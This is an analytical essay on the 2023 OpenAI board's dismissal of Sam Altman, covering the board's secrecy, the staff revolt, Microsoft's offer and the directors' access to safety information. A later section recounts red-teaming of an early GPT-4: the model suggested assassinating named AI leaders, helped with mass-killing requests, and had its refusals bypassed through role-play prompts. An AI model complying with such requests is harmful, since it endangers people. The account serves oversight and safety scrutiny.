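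According to Farrow, the directors who had fired Altman demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving. They evidently understood the purpose of an independent inquiry, but they obtained one only after the dismissal, when they could no longer decide who would run it or whether anyone would write down the result.

### Whether secrecy required speed

The directors' best defence is that they could not have prepared the dismissal any other way. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner testified about Altman's "resistance" to oversight and "manipulation" of the board's processes. If they were right about him, he would have stopped any full inquiry that gave him a chance to respond, and the directors might have been replaced.

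The fear was realistic. Altman had tried to remove Toner only weeks earlier, briefly with Sutskever's support. Four of the six directors wanted Altman out, so he needed to win back only one of them to force a tie and keep his job. Sutskever's reversal that November showed how quickly this could happen once colleagues and friends began to plead with him. The board therefore had good reason not to tell Altman or Brockman of its plan until it had voted.

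The board also had some reason to avoid the other people named in the memo. Kwon and Lightcap were senior executives who worked with Altman every day, and either might have gone straight to him. Secrecy may be a good argument for not interviewing them, but it does not seem to have been Sutskever's reason. He cited the risk of interference when Musk's lawyer asked why he had not sent Altman the memo. When Eddy asked why he had not checked his claims with the people concerned, he said it had not occurred to him.

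The directors could also have checked a good deal without alerting anyone. An outside lawyer, bound by confidentiality, could have marked every claim in the memo that rested on hearsay. A director could have asked, in the ordinary course of business, whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB.

The board no longer needed to keep its plans secret from Altman once Sutskever had read him the statement of dismissal. The four directors who voted to dismiss him could instead have suspended him that Friday while an outside firm investigated, and promised to hear his side. The staff might still have rebelled, and a suspended founder with powerful friends can organise a return as easily as a dismissed one. But the board would have been asking employees only to wait for an inquiry, rather than to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence. It would also have had a reason people could understand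 for saying little in public.

The directors could also have prepared the succession in secret. Murati already knew about the complaints, because she had supplied most of them, so the directors could have agreed with her on what she would tell the staff on Friday afternoon without telling anyone new.

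## Communication: the unexplained dismissal and the revolt that followed

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Mira Murati that she would be running OpenAI from the next day. That gave her less than 24 hours to prepare, according to court filings that GeekWire examined. Microsoft's executives got about 15 minutes' notice. By Sunday night the directors had lost Murati's support, and by Monday nearly all the staff were threatening to leave.

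### What each audience heard

Altman learned of his dismissal at noon Pacific time on Friday, and the company immediately announced it on its website. OpenAI (2023) devoted two sentences to Altman's failings and considerably more to Murati's qualifications. The directors wrote that they had conducted "a deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with what Sutskever and WilmerHale later said about it, and that they expected "a seamless transition". They also announced that Greg Brockman, the company's president, would give up the chairmanship but stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. They did not know whether he would accept this plan, and he resigned the same day.

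The staff met at 2 p.m., two hours after the news became public. By that night Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, had resigned. SiliconANGLE (2023), citing The Information, listed two more departures: Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher at OpenAI for seven years. Madry's departure should have worried the directors most, because they had appealed to OpenAI's mission in announcing the dismissal, and someone who worked on AI risk left within hours of hearing their case.

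The executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. The directors had not expected management to side with him so strongly or staff to be so willing to leave, according to *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a December 2023 Wall Street Journal interview with Helen Toner syndicated by Kanebridge News.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news from Murati rather than from a director. Fortune (2023) repeated an Axios report that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had one minute's warning before the announcement. GeekWire, drawing on the court filings, reports that Murati called him and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The later account is probably right, but in either case Microsoft could only listen. Murati had barely absorbed the news herself.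 Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

Murati seems to have received the fullest explanation. Field describes 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". This did not persuade her. By then she had apparently used her position as interim chief executive to rehire Altman, and she told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

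Emmett Shear, whom she described to Altman as a "rando twitch guy", replaced her that night. In a public post, Shear wrote that he had asked about the board's reasons before taking the job and that they did not include any specific disagreement over safety. He also promised an independent report on the whole process that led to his appointment, which did little to defend the directors who had chosen him. By Tuesday he was talking to the remaining directors while Altman and Microsoft discussed who should replace those directors.

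### What "not consistently candid" meant

The board worded its charge more precisely than its critics acknowledged. "Not consistently" describes a pattern and allows that Altman was sometimes candid. Candour is also broader than honesty, because an executive can lack it by leaving things out. The directors limited the charge to what Altman had told them, so they were not accusing him of misleading investors or customers. They added that his conduct had hindered the board in "its ability to exercise its responsibilities", which is serious because a board's main job is supervision.

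The announcement did not say what the chief executive had failed to be candid about. Its description could fit someone who gave evasive answers about product launches or someone who was hiding a fraud. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft's first concern was whether financial misconduct, a security problem or an ethical violation lay behind the decision. Field, who calls the announcement "strikingly vague", says outsiders filled the gap with conspiracy theories.

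Brad Lightcap's memo to the staff on Saturday made the directors' position worse. The board had dismissed Altman, the harshest penalty it could impose, and now the chief operating officer had assured employees that none of the usual grounds for dismissal applied. Someone who already liked Altman could reasonably conclude that the real reason was petty or ideological.

The ideological explanation spread. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the benefits of AI. Kanebridge News and *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) both quote the remark. Toner contradicted this explanation on X, writing that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company. But she posted this after she had stepped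 down, and at the height of the crisis she had made her account private.

The directors had another chance to explain the dismissal when they issued a new statement on Sunday. They said they stood firmly by the decision and that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. "Lack of transparency" means almost the same as "not consistently candid", and again they gave no example of it. Murati, whom the directors had called "uniquely qualified" two days earlier, texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", which Field takes as a reference to the Sunday statement.

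Altman answered the charge in court in May 2026. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to California Insider, adding that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". He was denying intent, which the board's wording had not mentioned. A director could accept his answer and still think that the board had been unable to rely on what he told it. The directors could have made that point much more effectively in 2023 if they had described one of the occasions they had in mind.

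### Why no examples followed

The directors had plenty of examples they could have used to explain the dismissal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the digest of Keach Hagey's reporting, lists several, including their surprise at learning that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. It adds that he denied benefiting from the fund. Toner gave another example in her May 2024 podcast interview, which Fortune covered: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." The most recent example dated from the weeks before the vote. According to Kanebridge News, the directors compared notes on Altman's campaign to remove Toner and concluded that he had left one of them with a false impression of what another thought about Toner.

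The board stayed silent partly to protect its sources. Two executives had come to the board in October 2023 with screenshots and said that they could not trust Altman, as Gizmodo reported from Toner's interview. Colleagues would soon have worked out who they were. Publishing the screenshots could have ended their careers at OpenAI, and it would have discouraged others from bringing complaints to the board. But the directors could have explained how they themselves had found out about ChatGPT and the fund, and what Altman had told each of them about Toner, without using the executives' material. The public might have read the account of what Altman said about Toner as her revenge, but the other two examples did not carry that risk.

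The role of legal risk is harder to establish. Sutskever testified that the independent directors had received "legal advice that wasn't very good", quoted in Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*, but neither he nor anyone else has shown that the lawyers told them to stay silent. Such advice would have been ordinary, since a lawyer who fears a defamation suit usually wants a client to publish as little as possible, and both sides had lawsuits in mind that weekend. Altman texted Murati that he was willing to walk away, but did not know what to do if the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me".

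Still, the directors had already taken most of the risk of a defamation claim on Friday, when they announced that Altman had not been candid with the board. Such an accusation damages an executive's reputation with or without examples. Truth is a defence to defamation in American law, so a documented example would have made the accusation easier to defend. If the lawyers wanted silence, they should have insisted on it before the directors published the charge. The directors could have announced only that they and Altman were parting. Instead, they started a fight by accusing him publicly, without giving enough detail to win it.

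Negotiations may also have kept the board from explaining the dismissal. In the early hours of Monday, Altman asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He was a party to the dispute, but he had little reason to make this up in a private message to someone who knew the situation. If the directors were discussing his return, a public list of his deceptions would have ended the talks. They would also have been discussing it in private while publicly calling their decision the only way to defend the mission. If they had not settled what outcome they wanted, they could hardly have explained it to anyone else.

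Confidentiality explains the silence better in the months that followed than in the five days that decided who would run OpenAI, when there was no investigation to protect. A witness has good reason not to argue her case in public while lawyers are collecting evidence. Toner declined to give the Wall Street Journal any specifics in December 2023, when WilmerHale's review was about to begin. When she promoted her podcast interview the following May, she called it her first long one since the investigation closed.

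### Nadella and "amateur city"

On 11 May 2026, Nadella told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that whenever he asked why the board had fired Altman, the directors "never gave me a specific answer". "It was amateur city as far as I'm concerned," he said. The Financial Times reports that he agreed a lack of candour would be grounds for dismissing a chief executive, but he wanted to know what it referred to. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he also thought a director should have contacted him beforehand as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", and he suspected that "jealousies" played a part.

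Nadella had strong reasons to remember it this way. Microsoft was a defendant, accused of helping Altman betray the charity's mission, and Musk's lawyers were asking why Nadella had taken Altman's side. If the directors had given him a detailed account of deception and he had backed Altman anyway, he would have seemed to care more about Microsoft's investment than about the charity's oversight. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and by the time of the trial its stake of about 27 per cent was worth just over $200 billion.

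But he had said much the same soon after the dismissal, when nobody was suing Microsoft. Fortune (2023) reported that in a television interview on Monday 20 November 2023, he said he was not aware of any specific acts by Altman behind the dismissal and knew only of the "breakdown in communications" that the board had mentioned. If the directors had given him particulars, they could have contradicted him the same day, but they did not. His complaint that he got no specific answer is therefore credible. "Amateur city" is his opinion of the people who withheld it, and it deserves less weight.

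The need for secrecy explains why the directors did not call Nadella before the vote. He might well have warned Altman, who would then, as Toner put it in an interview quoted by Techyes, "pull out all the stops" against them. But from noon on Friday, one of the directors could have been on the phone to Microsoft. Without showing Nadella any documents, they could have told him which subjects Altman had misled them about, that there was no fraud, and that Microsoft's access to the technology was safe. Nadella might still have preferred Altman, but he would have known the board's case when he decided.

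Microsoft, meanwhile, communicated well. Nadella gave interviews and assured customers that their services would continue. In a podcast with the reporter Kara Swisher, he said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". Shivon Zilis, the former director, told the court that she found this "terrifying" because it implied complete control. Nadella testified that he meant the technology, which Microsoft would still have had if OpenAI imploded. That was reassuring for customers but bad news for the directors, because it meant that OpenAI's staff could walk out and continue much of their work elsewhere.

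### Toner's remark about the mission

When warned that OpenAI could collapse, Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." Kanebridge News reports that her reply startled some of the executives in the room.

Sutskever and Toner remember the exchange differently. In his deposition, Sutskever said the executives had argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner answered that it would be consistent, and he thought she had "said it even more directly than that". Toner described resisting a threat rather than debating the organisation's purpose. She told the Journal that one of the company's lawyers had claimed the directors were legally bound to resign at once, since they would be in breach of their duties if the company fell apart. She called this an "intimidation tactic". She said she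 had meant that the mission did not by definition require OpenAI to exist, and added that the directors had "all worked very hard" to keep the company going.

The accounts hardly differ on the wording of the remark, and they are compatible, because a lawyer can make a threat and an argument at the same time. Neither witness is neutral, though. Toner was defending the remark two weeks after it had helped to make her notorious. Sutskever was recalling it almost two years later, and his memory of that weekend is open to dispute. Zvi notes in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that Toner has called Sutskever's account of the merger talks with Anthropic untrue.

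The remark is defensible as a statement about a charity's duties. American tax law requires a charity of OpenAI's kind to leave its assets to other charitable or public purposes if it dissolves, so the law allows for a purpose to outlast the organisation. The lawyer's claim, at least as Toner reports it, went too far. Courts generally ask whether directors acted in good faith and informed themselves properly, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. This board was open to criticism on whether it had informed itself properly, because it had checked few of the accusations, but the lawyer made a different argument.

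But "consistent with the mission" is a low standard. To justify risking the company, the directors needed some reason to think that humanity would be better off without OpenAI than with Altman running it. Sutskever could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which that was true, but said that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'". From Sunday night, the likely alternative to OpenAI was the same researchers doing the same work inside Microsoft, without a charity's board overseeing them. It is hard to see how that would have served the mission better.

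The remark was a disaster as crisis communication. Toner was speaking to people who had spent years building the company and held much of their wealth in it. When they told her they were afraid of losing it, she answered with a point about how its purpose was defined. She could truthfully have said that the board wanted OpenAI to succeed but had a legal duty to the mission. She could also have told them the board's plan for the next month, if it had one. By the early hours of Monday, Murati was telling Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" so long as he did not have his "hand on agi". Whether or not this was fair to the directors, their own former interim chief executive believed it and was in a position to pass it on.

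### The letter, the share sale and the offer from Microsoft

Counts of signatures on the staff letter vary because people kept signing it. By mid-afternoon on Monday, more than 95 per cent of some 770 employees had signed, or at least 732 people. Field puts the final count at more than 750, or about 97 per cent. By either count, only a few dozen employees did not sign, and some of them may have been on leave or otherwise unavailable.

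The signatories threatened to quit and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. Their stated complaint was about procedure. They told the directors that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had jeopardised their work, and objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days "against the best interests of the company". This is some evidence that the missing explanation mattered to them. But a letter drafted to attract as many signatures as possible will naturally focus on procedure, since people can agree on that whatever they think of Altman.

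The letter was also part of a negotiation. In the Sunday night texts, Altman asked Murati whether to send it to the board yet, and she answered that it "wouldn't matter". Early on Monday she told Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", because Sutskever had "signed our petition". Although the employees' anger was real, two experienced executives were deciding when and how to use it, with Microsoft informed at each step, and the directors had nobody comparable on their side.

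Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, according to press reports that autumn. For many of them, this would have been the first chance to sell shares earned over years of work. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and a mass departure would have left the company with little value to the buyers.

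Employees might have stayed if leaving had meant giving up the money, but Microsoft removed most of that cost. At 7.42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the dismissal, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8.25 that evening he passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that the lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman acknowledged the message.

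Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of taking on the OpenAI team at about $25 billion, including the value of shares that employees had not yet fully earned. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion, which may be the upper limit of the same estimate. Divided among 770 people, $25 billion comes to about $32 million each, although the actual amounts would have been very unequal. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He told the jury, "We wanted to hang on to the band," and said that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to join a competitor.

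He probably meant it, because a functioning OpenAI was worth more to Microsoft than a $25 billion payroll commitment. But he did not need to demand anything from the directors after publicly telling their entire staff that they had somewhere else to go.

### Whether openness could have won

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had called the directors bad at corporate politics, argues that the dismissal would have worked, and Murati could have become the permanent chief executive, if those involved had been "forthcoming about the reasons from the start" and had otherwise carried it out well. He blames Murati and Sutskever as well as the directors, because the two also refused to tell the staff or the public what had upset them. He thinks Murati did particular damage by refusing to support the board after setting events in motion.

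Casey Newton doubted at the time that any message would have saved the directors, because the employees liked Altman and cared little about the nonprofit. Evidence from the trial strengthens this view. Murati and Sutskever, who had made the case against Altman and knew the most about the accusations, both changed sides within three days. If they changed sides despite knowing the full case, it seems unlikely that a summary would have persuaded 770 people who had shares to sell and didn't want to lose a popular chief executive.

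This is a strong argument, but Sutskever's and Murati's reasons for giving way matter. Sutskever told the court that he had reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He had testified earlier that he was not concerned that weekend about losing his own shares. Robertson and colleagues report that Murati likewise said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Neither had concluded that the accusations were false. They gave way because they expected everyone else, who had not heard the accusations, to leave.

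An employee's decision to stay or go depended heavily on what colleagues would do. Few people want to resign alone or to be among the last thirty at a company that has lost its researchers. Early signals count for more in such a situation because each resignation or public endorsement changes what the next person expects. The directors had about two and a half days, from Friday noon until Sunday night, before Microsoft publicly offered to hire Altman and key members of his team. Leaving was still hard during that time, but the directors let most of it pass without giving employees any reason to hesitate.

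The chronology only partly supports the directors, though. Pachocki and the others resigned on Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. By Scott's account, a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman over the weekend to express their loyalty and say they would resign. Money cannot fully explain why people were willing to leave before anyone had promised to make up their losses. Some were loyal to Altman personally, and no statement about the Startup Fund would have changed their minds. Others were probably angry at how abruptly he was dismissed.

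Besides publishing examples, openness in Zvi's sense required Murati to tell the staff in person on Friday afternoon that she had raised these problems with Altman herself more than a year earlier, and that they had not gone away. Employees would have found it hard to dismiss her account as effective altruist ideology. The same facts would have carried much less weight from Toner or McCauley, whom most employees barely knew. Zvi's argument therefore depends on Murati's cooperation, which the directors could have tried to secure beforehand but could not have forced. If she had refused, the best choice might have been to wait.

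Later events are a poor test of either view. Toner gave her examples in May 2024, the trial produced many more, and Altman kept his job throughout. But by then a new board had replaced the old directors, and employees were no longer choosing between two possible leaders. The same disclosures might still have changed whom they followed in November 2023.

A good explanation on Friday would probably have helped most with Microsoft and the undecided executives. Nadella accepted in principle that a lack of candour justified dismissal, and he wanted the least disruptive way to protect Microsoft's investment. If he had believed that Murati was firmly in charge and knew why Altman had gone, he would have had less reason to spend Saturday preparing to offer the staff jobs at Microsoft. By Monday, the offer was public and Sutskever had signed the letter, and it is hard to see how any statement could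 have saved the directors. Experience in handling a crisis would have given them a chance, perhaps a fair one, but only if they had used it in the first two days.

### The exchange in *The Economist*

Toner and Tasha McCauley stood by the dismissal in The Economist on 26 May 2024, six months after they left the board. They cited the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They argued more broadly that a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, so governments have to regulate AI. They pointed to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety researchers as signs that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself was going badly.

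Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied for the new board a few days later. They did not accept Toner and McCauley's account, and they regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that WilmerHale had "thoroughly examined". Their first act as directors, they wrote, was to commission that outside review. They also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needed effective regulation.

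The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers evaded the question. They answered a charge nobody had made, that an immediate safety problem had led to the dismissal, when the board's stated reason was Altman's lack of candour. Marcus is right about the ChatGPT passage. The age of the underlying model may show that the launch was not dangerous, but it does not show that Altman was right to let the board learn of the launch on social media. But Toner and McCauley had made the evasion easier by defending a dismissal for lack of candour in an article about profit, regulation and the loss of safety researchers. A reader could easily have concluded that safety had been the reason for the dismissal.

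The directors' argument about incentives also affects how to judge their own conduct. If profit will always defeat a board like theirs, more skill would not have saved it, and their mistakes that November made little difference. The share sale and Microsoft's offer partly support this argument, but incentives do not explain why the directors published an accusation without an example, or why none of them called Nadella that afternoon. They had known for years before the vote that OpenAI depended on investors and staff, and the stronger they believed those pressures to be, the more carefully they needed to prepare for them.

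## Technical and safety expertise: what the directors knew and what they were told

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley knew that they could not judge for themselves how risky OpenAI's models were, and they had long wanted a fellow director who could. Critics later cited this gap as one reason the board failed in November 2023. But a director who doesn't know about a product launch, or wrongly believes that a feature has passed a review, may understand the subject well enough and have been told nothing, or something false. In several cases, the evidence from *Musk v. Altman* makes it possible to tell whether the directors lacked expertise or accurate information.

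### Who understood what

Almost all of the board's technical expertise came from directors who worked for OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, one of the field's leading researchers, could have explained a training run or a test result to the other directors, but he was an employee, and by his own account he seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley. The directors whose job was to check on management therefore had no scientist of their own to consult.

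Adam D'Angelo came closest to having technical expertise among the independent directors, having run software engineering at Facebook and built Poe on top of other companies' models. Toner's and McCauley's knowledge lay mainly in policy and the technology business. In testimony reported by Robertson and colleagues, Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", so that there is no clear-cut way to test one for safety. She also thought the methods of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A policy specialist can understand the limits of safety testing without being able to train a model, and this is one of the more useful things for a director to know. If no test can settle whether a model is safe, directors have to ask whether the staff followed a careful process, and they need honest reports of it.

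OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had viewed Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. The published transcript contains no answer, so it doesn't establish his view either way. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team preparing for AGI, thought the departing directors had safety experience that their successors lacked, according to Piedmont Exedra.

The directors had also seen some of the technology first-hand. Toner said in her deposition, excerpted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, that OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022. D'Angelo seemed to her to take his duties more seriously afterwards, because the technology was advancing.

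In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo should probably leave the board. This surprised Toner because the directors had agreed earlier that a conflict became unacceptable when a director was closely involved with a company training its own frontier models, and D'Angelo's product, Poe, only used models trained by others. Greg Brockman then gave a different reason, that having D'Angelo as both customer and director made communication inside the company difficult. Altman promised Toner that he would talk to D'Angelo about this problem. She later learned that he had not raised it and had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models.

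Toner concluded that the two founders had been looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Outsiders also worried about Poe, so the concern was plausible. But Altman's proposal would have removed the only independent director with a technical career. Although Toner was not an engineer, she understood the difference between using a model and training one well enough to see that Altman's stated reason did not fit the rule.

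The board also failed to recruit a safety expert. It considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, perhaps the same four candidates The New York Times had reported in 2023. Toner accepted a lawyer's description of Altman as "dragging his feet" and said Altman had contributed significantly to the deadlock. As she remembered it, he usually proposed people with a background in commercial startups.

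Altman had a reasonable argument for candidates with business experience, since governance specialists would soon complain that the board had too little of it. But the board had three vacancies by July 2023, enough to add both a safety researcher and an executive, and had still filled none of them by autumn.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She told the court that she was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", and that it led her to believe Altman did not want to help the board supervise him. Shivon Zilis, then still a director, testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally.

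Her phrase cannot be literally true, because Altman and Brockman were on the board. Sutskever, as chief scientist, presumably knew about the launch too, so three of the nine directors could have told the other six. The insiders' technical expertise did not help the outside directors if the insiders did not think to share what they knew.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers answered for OpenAI that ChatGPT was a research project built on an existing model. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who had spent the autumn of 2022 testing an early GPT-4 for OpenAI, offers independent support for that answer. He had reason to worry, and was relieved to see the company try out its safety controls on a weaker model first. In his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he calls this "a major positive update" and says that the controls worked far better than the ones he had tested, though people quickly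 found ways around them.

An expert director who heard about the launch in advance might therefore have approved it. In this case the board lacked information, and even an expert could not have reviewed a launch she did not know about. The directors could have required management to notify them before every public release, and experience of running boards might have led them to do so. Such a rule was easy to overlook while OpenAI was mainly a research laboratory, but its absence was harder to excuse after GPT-4 had impressed the directors that summer.

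### Approvals for GPT-4 and a release in India

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later requested the documentation and learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which draws on the journalist Ronan Farrow's account, adds that the most controversial features were among those not approved.

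In this case, Toner's expertise worked as it should. She needed to know that a safety approval should leave a record, that the controversial features were the ones to check, and whom to ask, but not how engineers had built the features. A director who knew less about safety reviews might have accepted Altman's word.

The directors' weakness was in their response, because they do not seem to have changed how they received such reports. A year later they were again relying on others to tell them what the DSB had or had not reviewed. Toner's explanation, given in a podcast interview quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), is that Altman could always offer "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation". That is believable, but the directors could have accepted what he said and still asked the DSB to send its decisions straight to them. This would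 have taken little effort and would not have required anyone to call him a liar.

McCauley learned of a second problem when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of the technology there without completing the required review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. The New Yorker published this account in April 2026. Zvi quotes it in *OpenAI #16*, along with a remark by Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, that the review requirement was "completely ignored".

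Campbell told the jury that the model was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had deployed through its search engine, Bing. She said it did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. If she was right, a technically expert director would probably not have been much alarmed by the model itself, but even an expert could not have assessed it without hearing about it. Since Microsoft had made the release, the directors' grievance against Altman was that he had kept quiet about a partner's breach, which is less serious than committing one.

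### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

The GPT-4 Turbo dispute in the autumn of 2023 comes closest to an outright lie about safety. Mira Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the deployment safety board (DSB). Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth. According to Tokenfeed, she contacted Jason Kwon, whose opinion was at issue, and made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

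In court, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked his expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review. If Murati's account is correct, the review took place, and Altman's statement did no harm to the process because a colleague checked it. He may still have lied to her, but that would be much less alarming for the public than releasing an unreviewed model.

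The directors do not seem to have been clear about this distinction at the time. Sutskever, the director best equipped to understand the model, admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether it had gone through the DSB. McCauley said of Altman's alleged misstatement that "we saw screenshots to that effect", but screenshots of what people wrote to one another are little evidence of what the DSB did. The directors lacked a document of the kind Toner had requested a year earlier, and there is no public evidence that any of them asked for it this time.

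There is also little evidence that the model was unusually dangerous. Labenz had a prompt asking GPT-4 to play a hacker and trick someone into revealing information, which had worked on every earlier version since his first tests. GPT-4 Turbo was the first to refuse it, although it still complied with a subtler prompt. This is a single narrow test, but it illustrates why the argument about GPT-4 Turbo never depended on technical knowledge, because showing that Altman had misrepresented a lawyer's opinion did not require showing that the model was unsafe.

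### Altman's answers

Altman has not publicly answered the claims about the GPT-4 approvals and the DSB in comparable detail. When Molo asked him at the trial whether he always told the truth, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He did not discuss the safety reviews individually in the exchanges Robertson and colleagues report.

The "misunderstandings" with the board that Altman regretted could explain some of this. An executive who has received one of three expected approvals may carelessly tell the board that he has all three, or may think a limited release by a partner in India is too small to mention. The GPT-4 Turbo claim is harder to explain this way, because Altman allegedly attributed a specific opinion to the legal department, and Murati checked it with the person concerned.

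The directors share the blame for the lack of a proper answer. Altman testified that when they dismissed him, they said only that he had not been consistently candid and declined to explain why. The New Yorker reported that they pressed him in a later call to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and that people on the call remember him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he did not recall this. Even if he said it, the remark is too vague to establish what he had said about any particular model. If the directors had put the approvals and the screenshots to him in writing, there would now be a reply from 2023 to compare with the documents.

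### A model that a director had not tried

Labenz's story suggests that the directors could have found out more for themselves. His company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer and received early access in August 2022 to the model that became GPT-4. He was so impressed that he asked to join the "red team", a group of outsiders who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can correct it. By his account, only half of the roughly 30 participants were active, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. He tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week.

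The version of GPT-4 that Labenz tested tried to satisfy any request. When he played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them, with reasons. OpenAI later gave him a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but it failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he thought the benefits far outweighed the harm. But he also said that the company did not have the model under control and that its successor might be too dangerous to release. When he asked what conditions a model had to meet before launch, the staff said they could not tell him.

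Labenz took his concerns to a member of the board on the advice of friends in AI safety research. The director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but she had never used it. She was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Labenz, who had been using the model as a customer for more than two months, was astonished. "I blame everyone here," he wrote. He thought any director who had not bothered to try GPT-4 was at fault, but also that Altman might have failed to make clear how much attention it deserved.

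Labenz published his account during the November 2023 crisis, about a year after the conversation, and it gives only his side. He does not name the director but refers to "her", so it must have been Toner, McCauley or Zilis. Zilis had left the board before the vote, so the director may not have been one of the four who dismissed Altman.

The account is still damaging, because trying a chatbot takes no technical training. Labenz knew little about how researchers measure language models when he began. A director at a demonstration sees what the presenter has chosen to show, but an hour alone with the early GPT-4 would have shown any of them that it would help with almost anything, which mattered more than any technical detail. Labenz later suggested that a new chief executive should try his hacker prompt on every release. The directors could have done that too, or asked someone they trusted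 to do it.

The director did look into Labenz's concerns. Meanwhile, another tester had told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and the company removed Labenz from the red team for talking to outsiders. When the director asked about him, OpenAI's staff told her he was not to be trusted. She thanked Labenz for the feedback, said she had heard he was guilty of indiscretions, and told him she would pursue the matter inside the company.

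OpenAI had a legitimate complaint if the tester had broken a confidence, but his description of the model could still have been accurate. The director could have repeated his experiments in an afternoon, and his character would then hardly have mattered. Because she had not used the model, she had to choose between his word and that of the people whose work he was criticising. Her failure to try it made the company's control over what she heard more harmful, and that control in turn made it more important that she try the model herself.

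### Whether a board needs experts to spot a false answer

Schizer, a law professor who had also run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers but don't manage the organisation, and that one of their main jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. He said that if Musk's side proved its version of the facts, the board could not accept a skipped safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. "What matters is the process issue," he said, as TechCrunch reports. On the same assumption, he said, the board also could not accept a chief executive who failed to provide complete and reliable information.

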